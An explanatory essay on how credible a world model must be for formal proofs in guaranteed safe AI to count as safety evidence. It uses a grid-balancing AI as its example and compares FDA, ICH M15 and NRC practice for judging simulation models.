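# How credible a world model must be before proofs about it count as safety evidence

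## What a proof about a world model does and does not show

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for AI systems that come with a quantitative guarantee about their behaviour. The guarantee may be a formal proof that a system always follows a stated rule, or a proven upper limit on the probability that it breaks the rule. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues defined and named the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Several of them, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, had already proposed such designs separately. *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), funds research on the mathematics and software that such guarantees would need.

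The proposals start from a weakness of testing. Developers check AI models largely with evaluations, which put a set of questions to the model, and with red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke it into bad behaviour. These methods can find faults, but finding none is weak evidence that none exist, because the tests cover a tiny share of what users might do. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. They want AI to become safer as bridges did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Structural theory made bridges safer because it was accurate about real bridges, so the comparison depends on the world model being accurate too.

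### The three components

The world model is a mathematical or learned description that predicts how the world will respond to the AI system's actions. The safety specification formally states which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. A complete proof can be recorded as a proof certificate, which a small, trusted program can check. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and according to Dalrymple and colleagues, a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker, so nobody has to trust or even understand the AI that found the proof.

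Suppose a developer offers a grid operator an AI that balances a regional power grid. Second by second, the AI decides how much each power station should generate and when each battery should charge, so that supply matches demand. The specification is that the region suffers no blackout. The developer supplies a world model of the grid, including its lines, generators, weather and customers, and a proof that, in this model, the chance of a blackout is below one in a million per year. A regulator must decide whether to let the AI take over. This case is invented, but Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the first thesis of the ARIA programme, named grid balancing as a possible demonstration. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding* describes a team in the same programme that works on AI coordination of electric vehicles, heat pumps and home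 batteries. The team's engineers say the industry has not yet adopted such AI because it lacks safety guarantees.

In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues put the general structure into mathematics. Let $S$ be the set of world states, $A$ the AI's possible actions and $O$ the observations it can receive. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions in the light of past observations and actions; in the example, it is the grid AI. A world model is a function

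$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S))$$

which takes the current state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what the AI will observe and which state comes next. It returns a set because some uncertainty comes without odds. An engineer can put probabilities on tomorrow's wind from past records, which is Bayesian uncertainty. Nobody has good odds on what a flustered operator in the neighbouring region will do. For that sort of uncertainty, known as Knightian, the model lists the possibilities and the proof has to hold for every one of them.

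The safety specification is a function $\psi(\pi, m)$ that gives a number between 0 and 1 for each policy $\pi$ and world model $m$, such as one minus the probability of a blackout. The verifier computes or bounds that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

The inputs of $\psi$ are a policy and a model, and the actual grid appears nowhere in the mathematics. The informal definition in the same paper does require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to overapproximate reality, which means allowing for everything the real system can do and usually more. But the verifier cannot check that requirement, because it has access only to the model.

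### The "if" in the guarantee

The developer has therefore proved a conditional. Let $M$ stand for "the world behaves as the model describes" and $G$ for "the system meets its specification". The proof establishes $M \Rightarrow G$, so anyone who wants to conclude $G$ has to establish $M$ separately. In *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, Dalrymple (2025) likewise says that the guarantee for power grids holds so long as the setting in which the AI works is consistent with the mathematical model. If the grid does something that the model excludes, the proof no longer applies. The power may well stay on, but the proof no longer supports the figure of one in a million.

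Real grids sometimes fail in ways their operators did not expect. On 28 April 2025, a cascade of excess voltage blacked out Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission system operators, called the event the first of its kind. In about twenty seconds, three groups of disconnections took some 2,000 megawatts of Spanish generation off the grid, and automatic emergency load shedding could not stop a collapse of this type. When Dalrymple's article appeared a few weeks later, experts at Spain's grid operator still suspected fluctuating renewable output and trouble with synchronisation. If a developer had proved a controller safe in 2024, relative to a model in which such a cascade could not occur, the proof could have been flawless and the blackout could still have happened.

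A proof also takes the specification as given. If the developer defined a blackout as the loss of power to the whole region, the grid AI could satisfy the specification while leaving one town without power every evening.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world may be too complex for anyone to model accurately enough. One of their replies is that the guarantee can account for the model's uncertainty. Suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, and that a policy provably meets its specification over $n$ steps of the model. Then the policy meets the specification in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For $\epsilon = 0.001$ and a thousand steps, this is about 37%. The calculation is correct, but it requires a value for $\epsilon$ that the proof does not provide.

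Another of their replies is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably must live in a world predictable enough to model. This seems weaker than it looks. It suggests that an accurate model could exist, but that model might be inside a neural network that nobody can read, and an AI could black out a region without being especially good at planning. Their best reply is that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down. Written assumptions can still be false, but having them is a real advantage over a set of tests whose assumptions nobody has listed.

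### Why outcomes need a model and outputs do not

Some guarantees do not depend on whether a world model is accurate. One example is adversarial robustness, the property that small, malicious changes to an AI's input do not change its output much. A verifier can establish this from the AI system alone, because it concerns only the relation between inputs and outputs. The grid AI might have a similar property, such as never ordering a power station to exceed its rated output, whatever its sensor readings.

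"No blackout" is different because whether an order to a power station leads to a blackout depends on the state of the lines, the weather, the other generators and the customers, none of which is part of the AI. Dalrymple concluded in the 2024 thesis that specifications about inputs and outputs alone cannot define any physical kind of safety. To state a requirement about what happens in the environment, one first needs a mathematical model of it.

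A developer who proves that the AI's outputs follow a rule, instead of proving that the AI prevents blackouts, still relies on assumptions about the grid. Whether following the rule prevents blackouts depends on how the grid behaves, so the developer makes those assumptions when choosing the rule instead of in the proof. The rule may still be worth having.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues place different kinds of world model on a scale from 0 to 5, according to how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The grid examples below do not come from their paper.

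| Level | World model | Example for a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the implementation | An AI that learned from past control-room decisions, with no separate account of the grid |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts the next second's voltages from years of measurements |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which developers test by checking that it gives enough credence to particular human-made models | A system that proposes many causal models of the grid and gives high probability to the standard engineering one |
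| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | A model of generators, lines and demand that power engineers have read line by line |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physics | A model of a transmission line, with a proof that its range of voltages includes every voltage the laws of physics allow |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in all possible worlds | The rule that the AI never orders a station above its rated output, whatever its sensors report |

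"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" charts which named research programmes belong to the guaranteed safe AI family, which may qualify and which fail, but it does not set a minimum level for the world model. Level 0 cannot qualify, because the definition requires a world model and level 0 has none. Level 2 can, since the paper counts Bengio's proposal for a cautious "scientist" AI among the central examples of the family and expects it to produce a model at level 2, or at level 4 if it passes further checks. The paper also includes Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's plan to build on the laws of physics, at level 4. Level 5 has no world model either, but a specification that holds in all possible worlds does not need one. The definition does not explicitly exclude a level 1 simulator, but it is hard to see how anyone could show that an unreadable network covers every effect that matters.

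The upper levels are demanding, so the paper seems generous in placing the models that engineers write by hand, for aircraft controllers or self-driving cars, at level 4 or 5. An engineer can write a clear model by hand and still be wrong about traffic. The paper notes that even a perfect model of physics would leave gaps. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply. On the grid, the equivalent might be a circuit breaker that is out of service but that nobody has recorded as such. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal and acknowledges that sound abstractions of physical laws remain hard to construct.

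One system can mix levels. The grid AI's developer could use a physics-based model for transformers and a much looser one for customers. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should list a range of things people might do, without assigning probabilities, and that the verifier should check the specification against each. Another option is to learn the model in a form that a verifier can handle. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model as they act and build a symbolic abstraction of it for formal analysis. It cites earlier work in which researchers learned world models with a measurable abstraction error.

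### What it means for a model to be credible

The scale sorts models by how people build and check them, not by how well a particular model matches the world. A level 1 simulator with good data might predict a grid's behavior better than a level 3 model that is wrong despite an expert audit. Engineers in other fields call the missing quality credibility, meaning trust, based on evidence, in a model's predictions for a stated use.

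Each part of that definition matters. *Validation and Trustworthiness of Multiscale Models of Cardiac Electrophysiology*, a review of computer models of the heart, gives two older versions. One is belief in a model's predictive capability for an intended use. The other is people's willingness to trust its predictions. Good marketing could raise that willingness, so the definition has to include the evidence. The stated use matters because a power grid model good enough for planning next year's maintenance may be useless for predicting the half-second after a lightning strike.

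The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes V&V 40, a standard for models of medical devices. According to *In silico trials*, the standard groups the work of establishing credibility into verification, validation and applicability.

Verification means checking that a model is implemented and solved correctly. *Adapting modeling and simulation credibility standards to computational systems biology* divides it into code verification and calculation verification. Code verification checks for errors in the source code and numerical algorithms, for example by running benchmark problems with known solutions. For the grid model, an engineer might run the solver on a small network whose voltages can be calculated by hand. Calculation verification estimates the error in the results caused by rounding or by dividing continuous time into steps.

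Validation means comparing a model's predictions with observations of the real world. For example, when a line on a power grid trips, an engineer can check whether the model would have predicted the voltages that instruments recorded. *Verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification of finite element analysis results*, a study of spinal screws, gives the usual shorthand that verification is about building the model correctly and validation is about building the right model.

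Applicability is the relevance of the validation evidence to the use in question. Suppose all the recorded line trips happened in mild weather with human operators in charge. The regulator may learn little from them about a heatwave with the AI in charge, particularly since the AI will run the grid in ways no human did. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that using powerful AI is likely to create novel situations, so developers should assume that conditions will shift.

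The word "verification" is confusing here because engineers and computer scientists use it differently. An engineer who has verified the grid simulator has checked its code and calculations. In computer science, formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, which is the verifier's job in guaranteed safe AI. A computer scientist who has formally verified the grid AI has proved something about how it behaves inside the simulator. Neither kind of verification requires measurements from a real grid.

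Proofs are becoming the easier part. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand of its programme, for which it had set aside £18 million. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that many of the capabilities the strand was meant to develop would probably soon arrive by default in frontier models. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann expected that as proof search scales up, trust will depend on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, which humans will have to audit carefully. A small program can confirm to the grid regulator that the certificate is valid, but the certificate's guarantee applies only if the grid behaves as the model describes. The regulator still has to decide what evidence would justify accepting that condition.

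## How medicines and device regulators judge a model

Regulators of medicines and medical devices have faced a similar decision for years. A manufacturer may want to submit a simulation of a heart valve in place of a laboratory test, or a drug company may want to use a model to decide which patients in a trial can go home after a dose. Because no model is perfectly accurate, the regulator asks how much harm would follow if people relied on the model and it was wrong, and expects evidence in proportion to that harm.

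The method comes from ASME's 2018 V&V 40 standard. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) based its guidance for device manufacturers on that standard. The FDA issued a draft in December 2021, as Mezher reported in *Computational modeling and simulation* (2022), and published the final version, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), in November 2023.

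Drug modellers borrowed the same framework. *Development of best practices in physiologically based pharmacokinetic modeling* summarises a workshop at which Colleen Kuemmel of the FDA proposed using it for models of how the body absorbs and clears a drug. The white paper *Scientific and regulatory evaluation of mechanistic in silico drug and disease models* applies a similar approach to three real cases from drug development.

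In January 2026 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common rules, adopted a guideline called M15. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) published it as *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026), and it took effect in the EU on 23 July. The FDA published the American version, *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), in June. ICH adapted some of M15's concepts from V&V 40, so largely the same method now covers devices in the United States and medicines there and in the EU. The FDA's versions are recommendations, and a company may use another approach if it satisfies the law.

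### The question, and the model's part in answering it

The device guidance has nine steps. An FDA scientist presented them to manufacturers in a webinar, using the example of a metal implant that might crack after many cycles of loading (Pathmanathan, 2024).

The manufacturer first states the question of interest, the real-world question that the decision depends on. For the implant, it is whether the device resists fatigue fracture under the worst radial loading that engineers expect. "Is the device safe?" would be too broad. The question also has to be about the world, which rules out the verifier's question because it concerns only the world model. The grid regulator would ask whether the real region will suffer a blackout with the AI in charge.

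The manufacturer then defines the context of use, which is the model's role and scope in answering that question. The manufacturer describes what the model represents, its main inputs and outputs, and any other information that will help answer the question. In the implant example, engineers combine the model's predictions with physical fatigue tests to estimate a safety factor, which is the margin between what the device can bear and what it will have to bear. Under M15, the context of use also includes a description of the data used to build the model.

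The third step is to assess model risk, the possibility that the model leads to a wrong decision that harms someone. It has two parts. Model influence is the weight of the model's output in the decision, relative to other evidence. Decision consequence is the harm a wrong decision could cause. The FDA's scale for it runs from inconvenience for the patient to serious injury or death.

Influence depends on the use as much as on the model. *Fluid-structure interaction simulation of mechanical aortic valves*, a review of heart valve simulations, describes two uses for simulations of the same kind of valve. The first is to check that the valve opens wide enough for blood to flow, where the simulation may replace the laboratory test entirely. The second is to judge whether the valve could cause clots or damage blood cells, where the simulation has less influence because the authors expect manufacturers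 to combine it with experiments. Influence also varies with use for software inside a device. At the FDA's webinar (2024), Pathmanathan rated influence lower if a clinician also consults other information, and high if the simulation alone determines the patient's therapy.

Model risk depends on how the model is used, so the same grid simulator might carry low risk when engineers use it to schedule maintenance and high risk when a regulator uses it to approve an AI controller.

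### How influence and consequence combine

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), draft guidance on AI models used in drug decisions, contains two hypothetical cases that show how the two parts combine.

Drug A sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant was observed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, but the data showed some were at low risk. The company now proposes to use an AI model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and to send the low-risk group home. Influence is high because the model alone determines who goes home. Consequence is also high because a participant wrongly classed as low-risk could have the reaction far from proper treatment. The FDA therefore rates the model risk as high.

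Drug B is an injection supplied in multi-dose vials. The manufacturer wants an AI system to detect wrong fill levels from images of every vial. The consequence is again high, since a wrong volume can lead to medication errors. But the manufacturer also measures the volume directly in a sample from each batch, so the FDA rates influence as low and the model risk as medium.

M15 has a similar scheme that rates influence, consequence and model risk as low, medium or high. It fixes the model risk rating for two combinations of influence and consequence, and requires a written justification for the rating in the others.

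| | Low consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Low influence | Low | Medium for Drug B; M15 leaves it to the justification |
| High influence | M15 leaves it to the justification | High |

When the two ratings differ, M15 allows the more important one to determine the result and says the company should explain why. Even if the risk rating must never fall when influence or consequence rises, and the two corners are fixed as above, there are still 136 ways to fill in the three-by-three matrix.

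M15 is firmer about influence. When the model's output is the sole support for a decision, the company should generally rate influence as high. Considerable evidence from other sources can lower the rating to medium or low. In the FDA draft, consequence depends only on the decision, so a company cannot reduce it by giving the model a smaller role. The company can reduce only influence, by adding other evidence, as the maker of Drug B did.

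A proof about the grid AI is an output of the world model in this sense. If the proof is the only evidence the developer offers, influence is high under the sole-support rule. The consequence is also high, because a regional blackout can kill people. The developer could lower the influence by adding evidence that does not come from the same model. Simulating ten thousand storms in that model would not lower it, because an error in the model could invalidate both the proof and the simulations.

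M15 adds a rating, called model impact, that the device guidance does not have. It measures how far the company's plan departs from what regulators normally expect for the question. The rating shows where a company should talk to the regulator early, and does not feed into model risk. A proof about an AI controller would presumably rate high, because no grid regulator has an established practice for such proofs.

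### What counts as credibility evidence

The manufacturer then plans what evidence to gather. The FDA defines credibility evidence as anything that could support a model's credibility, and sorts it into eight categories.

| Category | What it consists of |
|---|---|
| Code verification results | Tests for errors in the software that implements the equations |
| Model calibration evidence | The fit between the model and the data that engineers used to tune it |
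| Bench test validation results | Comparison with laboratory tests |
| In vivo validation results | Comparison with data from animals or patients |
| Population-based validation results | Comparison of a range of simulated patients with statistics for a real population, without matching individuals |
| Emergent model behaviour | Signs that the model reproduces a known phenomenon that nobody built into it |
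| Model plausibility evidence | Reasons to think that the equations, assumptions and inputs are sound |
| Calculation verification or uncertainty quantification under the conditions of use | Estimates of numerical error, or of the effect of uncertain inputs, in the simulations that bear on the question |

The FDA does not rank the categories, and a manufacturer may add others. They are the agency's main extension of V&V 40, which implicitly assumes that engineers will validate a model against well-controlled laboratory tests designed for that purpose. This works for some models, such as those of how metal implants heat up in an MRI scanner. Engineers can hardly measure the damage in patients, so they check the heating model on a test bench. Models of whole patients or populations need other comparators. In comments on the draft, SIMCor, a scientific consortium, asked the FDA to add a category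 for real-world data, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The final list has no category with that name.

The FDA recommends that each submission contain some evidence from code verification, some from calculation verification, and some that the model can reproduce real-world behaviour. Validation satisfies the last item, but calibration, emergent behaviour or plausibility evidence may also satisfy it. Calibration is much weaker than validation, because a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit the data engineers tuned it on and still fail elsewhere. At the FDA webinar, Pathmanathan said good calibration results can sometimes support credibility but often only complement validation.

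For each kind of evidence the manufacturer lists credibility factors, which are the aspects that make the evidence stronger or weaker. Each factor has a gradation, a series of levels from less to more rigorous. One factor for laboratory validation is the number of test samples, and Pathmanathan gives this gradation for it:

- (a) a single sample
- (b) several samples, but too few to be statistically relevant
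- (c) a statistically relevant number of samples

The manufacturer chooses a target level based on the model risk. A medium risk could justify level (b). For a grid model, a similar factor might be the number of recorded line failures that engineers compare with its predictions, again ranging from one to enough for statistical analysis.

In the implant example, the consequence is high because a fracture could seriously injure the patient, but the model's influence is below high because the manufacturer also has physical fatigue tests. If the manufacturer decides on a medium model risk, it might plan to load several implants on a test bench and compare the measured strains with the predicted ones. It would also verify the code and estimate the numerical error. It would then explain why this evidence would be enough for the fatigue question if the results are as good as expected. The FDA suggests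 that the manufacturer submit the whole plan for early feedback, through a procedure called a Q-Submission, before it runs the tests.

### Deciding that the evidence is enough

After the tests, the manufacturer judges adequacy again, this time with the results. Pathmanathan suggests considering whether the tests covered every relevant feature of the model, what the limitations are, and how close the predictions come to a safety threshold. A manufacturer that missed one of its goals may still argue that the results are adequate. Finally, the manufacturer writes a report on the model's credibility, separate from the results of the simulation study.

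The distance between a model's prediction and the safety threshold can matter more than the size of the model's error. Suppose a model predicts that an implant can bear three times the worst expected load, and bench tests show that the model overestimates strength by up to 20%. The true margin is then at least 2.5, so the error hardly matters. If the predicted margin were 1.1, the same error could mean that the implant breaks below the worst expected load. *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques*, a study of simulated blood flow, applies the same reasoning to red blood cell damage. It compares the gap between simulation and experiment with the gap between the simulated stress and the stress at which cells break.

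The framework does not specify how much credibility is enough, and the FDA guidance sets no required level for any type of submission. Pathmanathan explained that manufacturers and the relevant FDA office have to determine the level case by case, and that the final decision takes clinical and engineering judgement. The nozzle study acknowledges that even with rigorous figures for uncertainty, the decision that a model is sufficiently validated "is often subjective". Regulators in some other industries do set numerical acceptance rules.

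M15 also leaves the level open, but it asks the company to commit itself earlier. The company should define technical criteria, the standards that the model and its results have to meet for the particular question, and explain how they match the model risk. ICH recommends writing the criteria into an analysis plan before seeing the data or running the analysis. If the company later departs from the plan, it should justify the change in its report. M15 only encourages external validation, the comparison with independent data that is the most informative test, though it acknowledges that this can be essential in some cases, without specifying which.

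Under M15's definition, a model's results become evidence only after the company's team of specialists has assessed the model against the framework and concluded that the results are fit to inform the answer. By that standard, a valid proof certificate for the grid AI would be only a result until someone had shown that the world model was credible enough for the decision.

### Models that learn from data

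The FDA's device guidance covers models built from first principles, such as the laws of physics or known biological mechanisms. It excludes standalone statistical and machine-learning models. For a hybrid, which combines equations with learned parts, it covers only the equations. A grid regulator that copied this guidance could apply it to a physics-based model of transmission lines, but not to a neural network that predicts voltages from past measurements. M15 has no such limit and includes machine learning among its methods. Companies following it should consider problems specific to each method, such as overfitting, where a model fits random quirks in its training data.

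The FDA's fullest treatment of learned models is the January 2025 draft that contains the Drug A and Drug B examples. It sets out seven steps for the company: define the question of interest, define the context of use, assess the model risk, plan how to establish the model's credibility, carry out the plan, document the results and any deviations, and determine whether the model is adequate. The FDA based the first three steps on ideas from V&V 40, and noted that ASME had developed that standard for physics-based models.

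The risk rating carries over to AI, but the evidence is different because a physics-based model rests largely on known equations, whereas a learned model rests on data. Under the draft, the company should therefore explain where the training data came from, whether they are relevant and reliable, and how the developers trained and tuned the model. It should test the model on data not used to develop it, perhaps from another clinical trial or health system. It should also give confidence intervals for every measure of performance and explain why the test data apply to the intended use. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the person and the model together.

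The amount of detail the FDA asks for depends on the model's risk. It may ask for very little for some low-risk models. For high-risk models, it may ask for everything on its list and more, with stricter performance criteria.

If the evidence falls short, the draft gives the company five options:

- add other kinds of evidence, so that the model has less influence
- assess the model more rigorously, or develop it further with more data
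- introduce controls that reduce the risk
- change the modelling approach
- abandon or revise the context of use

Only the second and fourth options involve further work on the model, while the others change what depends on it. The grid AI's developer could likewise ask for a smaller role, in which the AI advises human operators who give the orders. A world model that was not credible enough to let the AI give orders itself might be credible enough for this advisory role.

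The draft also covers what happens after approval. A learned model can get worse when new inputs differ from its training data, a difference the FDA calls data drift. In drug manufacturing, where a model may run for years, the agency wants companies to keep measuring its performance and to repeat parts of the assessment after significant changes.

This draft was still not final or for implementation in the autumn of 2026, according to the vendor guide *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (IntuitionLabs, 2026), last updated on 18 October. RAPS reported in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* that the FDA's drug centre had added AI to its list of planned guidance for the year in July. Leadership departures may have slowed the work. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the FDA's commissioner and its chief AI officer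 had both left. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as its contact in the drug centre, told Bilodeau that it was now unclear who leads AI efforts across the agency.

On 14 January 2026 the FDA (2026) announced a more general set of ten principles that it had drawn up with its European counterpart, the EMA, under the title *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*. They apply to AI that generates or analyses evidence at any stage from laboratory studies to manufacturing and monitoring after approval. The agencies offer them as points for companies to consider, so the principles do not commit anyone to a particular standard of evidence.

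### Whether applicants can argue the ratings down

The main idea of V&V 40 is that the credibility a model needs should match the model risk. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* applies this idea to devices that automatically adjust a critically ill patient's treatment and are developed partly with simulated patients. These are perhaps the medical devices most like the grid AI, since both control something their developers know partly through a model.

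Regulators have good reason to match evidence to risk. If they demanded the same evidence for every model, the standard would be either too expensive for minor uses or too weak for dangerous ones. A fixed list of tests would also suit some models badly. Even with a flexible framework, RAPS reported, some commenters on the FDA's device draft wanted separate guidance for large models of drug action, because the general guidance suited only some of those models. Matching evidence to risk also gives companies a good incentive. A company that finds the requirements for its model too heavy can reduce them by collecting independent evidence, which makes the decision safer even if the model is wrong.

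The applicant proposes the ratings and benefits when they are low. It can argue that the decision rests mostly on other evidence, which lowers influence, or that a wrong decision would seldom lead to harm, which lowers consequence because both the FDA and M15 count the likelihood of harm as well as its severity. When the two ratings differ, it can argue about which matters more. The device guidance also lets a manufacturer define its own credibility factors and gradations.

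Drug B shows how much room there is for judgment in rating influence. The FDA rates the AI's influence as low because the manufacturer measures the volume in a sample of vials. But if the filling machine gets one vial in a thousand wrong and the manufacturer measures fifty vials from each batch, the chance that the sample contains a bad vial is about 5%. The sample is a real check on the AI for faults that affect a whole batch, but catching rare faults depends almost entirely on the AI, so one could reasonably call its influence high.

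Regulators have several safeguards against companies choosing risk ratings that suit them. M15 requires a justification for each rating. The FDA encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and the plan before they do the work, when disagreements are easier to settle. According to the consultancy RegDesk, a device manufacturer that aims for less rigour than the model risk suggests has to explain why that is sufficient. Under M15, the company should also submit the data and code behind its results, or have them available for review, so that a regulator can check the analysis.

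These safeguards work well against a company that changes its criteria after seeing disappointing results, because the plan is on record. They work less well against a company that argues for a low rating from the start, because the regulator can dispute the written justification only if its staff understand the model well enough. The sole-support rule is more useful here, since it is usually easy to see whether a decision has any support apart from the model. A grid regulator could adopt the rule almost unchanged.

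The scale also stops at "high", which is a harder problem for AI. Its top level for devices is serious injury or death, and mistakenly discharging one participant in the Drug A trial is enough to reach it. A regional blackout that could kill many people would get the same rating. That may be tolerable for implants and medicines, which mostly harm patients one at a time and which doctors can stop using when problems appear. A regulator that used the same three levels for the grid AI could not require more evidence than a single implant needs unless it added levels above "high" or set a limit on how likely the world model is to be wrong.

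## How nuclear, space, aviation and road regulators judge a simulation

The FDA and ICH leave open how much evidence a model needs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) answers part of that question with a number. Reactor safety has long depended on simulation, because nobody can break a main coolant pipe at a working power station to see whether the emergency cooling works. Engineers of spacecraft, aircraft and driverless cars can test more of what they build, and their regulators differ on what must be tested and what can be simulated.

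### Ranking the physics of a reactor accident

If a large pipe breaks, a water-cooled reactor loses coolant and its fuel heats up. US rules require the operator to show that the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel, would stay below 1,204°C, and to meet four other criteria. The operator does this with an evaluation model, the NRC's term for the computer programs plus all the inputs, assumptions and procedures needed to apply them to a particular accident.

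The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.203 explains how to develop such a model. According to the Federal Register (2006), the NRC issued it alongside guidance on the same subject for its own reviewers. The process has twenty steps in four groups:

1. The developer states which accident and type of plant the model is for, and which figures of merit matter, such as the peak cladding temperature. Specialists list the physical processes that could affect those figures and rank them by importance.
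2. The developer collects experimental data on the important processes and runs new experiments where data are missing.
3. The developer builds the model.
4. The developer compares the model with the experiments, first equation by equation and then as a whole, and estimates its biases and uncertainties. If the model is inadequate, the developer goes back to an earlier step.

Engineers call the ranking a phenomena identification and ranking table. A process near the top needs good equations and good data, while a crude treatment may be enough for one near the bottom. For a question about the first ten seconds after a grid fault, power engineers might rank the generators' response to a voltage rise high and the slow warming of underground cables low.

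The weakness is that if the panel doesn't list a process, no experiment will test it. In 2025, a cascade of excess voltage blacked out Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E called it the first of its kind, so a panel that met in 2024 might well have ranked such a cascade low or left it out.

The experiments give some protection against this. Some isolate a single process, such as steam and water rushing out of a broken pipe. Others reproduce the whole cooling system at reduced scale, usually with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel, and can reveal interactions that nobody thought to list. Japan's Large Scale Test Facility, for example, is as tall as a real plant but has 1/48 of the volume.

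A miniature distorts some effects. A vessel of full height with 1/48 of the volume is about seven times narrower, so it has about seven times as much wall for each litre of water, and the wall stores and leaks heat. The developer must identify which effects the scale distorts and argue that the model's accuracy on the miniature also holds for the full-sized plant. The grid AI's developer would have one advantage, because real grids have faults all the time and instruments record them, but no laboratory can build a small copy of a region and its customers.

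NRC staff review the finished model. The Commission's independent panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed the draft guide itself, as recorded in its letter *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1120 and Standard Review Plan Section 15.0.2* (2002). Approving a method does not approve its use at every plant. The NRC's guidance on cooling calculations describes its listed models as acceptable "in a generic sense only", and the applicant must still justify them for each plant. A grid regulator could likewise reject a proof about one region if it relied on a world model approved only for another.

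### Pessimistic and best-estimate models

The NRC's instructions to reviewers let an applicant either calculate an accident with demonstrably conservative results or calculate it realistically and estimate the uncertainty.

The conservative approach is the older one. Appendix K of the NRC's licensing rules prescribes pessimistic assumptions, such as fuel that gives off 20% more heat after shutdown than a 1971 standard predicts. The engineer doesn't need to know exactly how uncertain the model is, as long as the assumptions are pessimistic enough to more than offset its errors. But a plant may then have to run at lower power than safety requires.

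Engineers can also choose an assumption that is pessimistic about one kind of failure but optimistic about another. On a power grid, assuming very high customer demand is cautious about low voltage. But voltages tend to rise when demand is low, so the same assumption is optimistic about overvoltage, the kind of failure that hit Spain.

Since 1988 operators have been allowed to use a best-estimate model instead, which aims to be as realistic as possible and comes with an uncertainty analysis. In the preface to a draft standard, the Atomic Energy Society of Japan traces the approach to an NRC method for assessing a program's scaling, applicability and uncertainty. Engineers developed that method for pipe breaks and later applied it to other disturbances. The preface also mentions research, mostly in Europe and the United States, that uses such methods to bring safety margins closer to what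 plants need. Replacing a fixed margin with an uncertainty analysis benefits the regulator only if the analysis is right.

### Where the 59 runs come from

The rule for best-estimate models requires a high probability that the plant stays within the criteria. NRC staff accept 95% as a high probability, and applicants normally demonstrate it with 95% confidence, a combination engineers call "95/95".

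The two figures mean different things. Suppose an engineer is unsure about forty inputs, such as the reactor's exact power and the rate at which steam carries heat away, and gives each a range of values with probabilities. Each run of the simulation draws one value for every input and produces one peak temperature. The first 95% defines $T_{95}$, the temperature that 95% of all possible runs would stay below. $T_{95}$ is unknown because the engineer can make only a limited number of runs. The second 95% is the confidence that the reported temperature is at least as high as $T_{95}$.

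The American statistician Samuel Wilks worked out in the 1940s how many runs this takes. One random run has a 0.95 chance of staying below $T_{95}$, so $n$ independent runs all stay below it with probability $0.95^n$. The hottest of the $n$ runs therefore reaches $T_{95}$ or more with probability $1 - 0.95^n$. To make that at least 0.95, the engineer needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

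The engineer needs 59 runs, because 59 is the smallest whole number $n$ for which $1 - 0.95^n$ is at least 0.95. If the hottest of the 59 runs stays below 1,204°C, the engineer can report with 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible runs would stay below that temperature.

The result holds for any number of uncertain inputs and needs no assumption about how the temperatures are distributed. But the engineer must choose the right ranges for the inputs and report the first batch. A company that ran three batches and submitted the one with the lowest maximum would raise its chance of understating $T_{95}$ from about 5% to about 14%.

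An important limitation is that all 59 runs use the same model. If the hottest run reaches 1,150°C but the model omits a process that would add 80 degrees, the true figure is 1,230°C, which is above the temperature limit, and another ten thousand runs would not reveal it. Engineers can account for some model error by treating it as an input. For example, if experiments show that a heat-transfer equation is off by up to 20%, they can multiply its result by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. This works for errors that somebody has measured, but not for a process missing from the model, because there is no result to multiply.

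A formal proof about the grid AI has the same limit, even though it covers every case the world model allows rather than just 59 runs.

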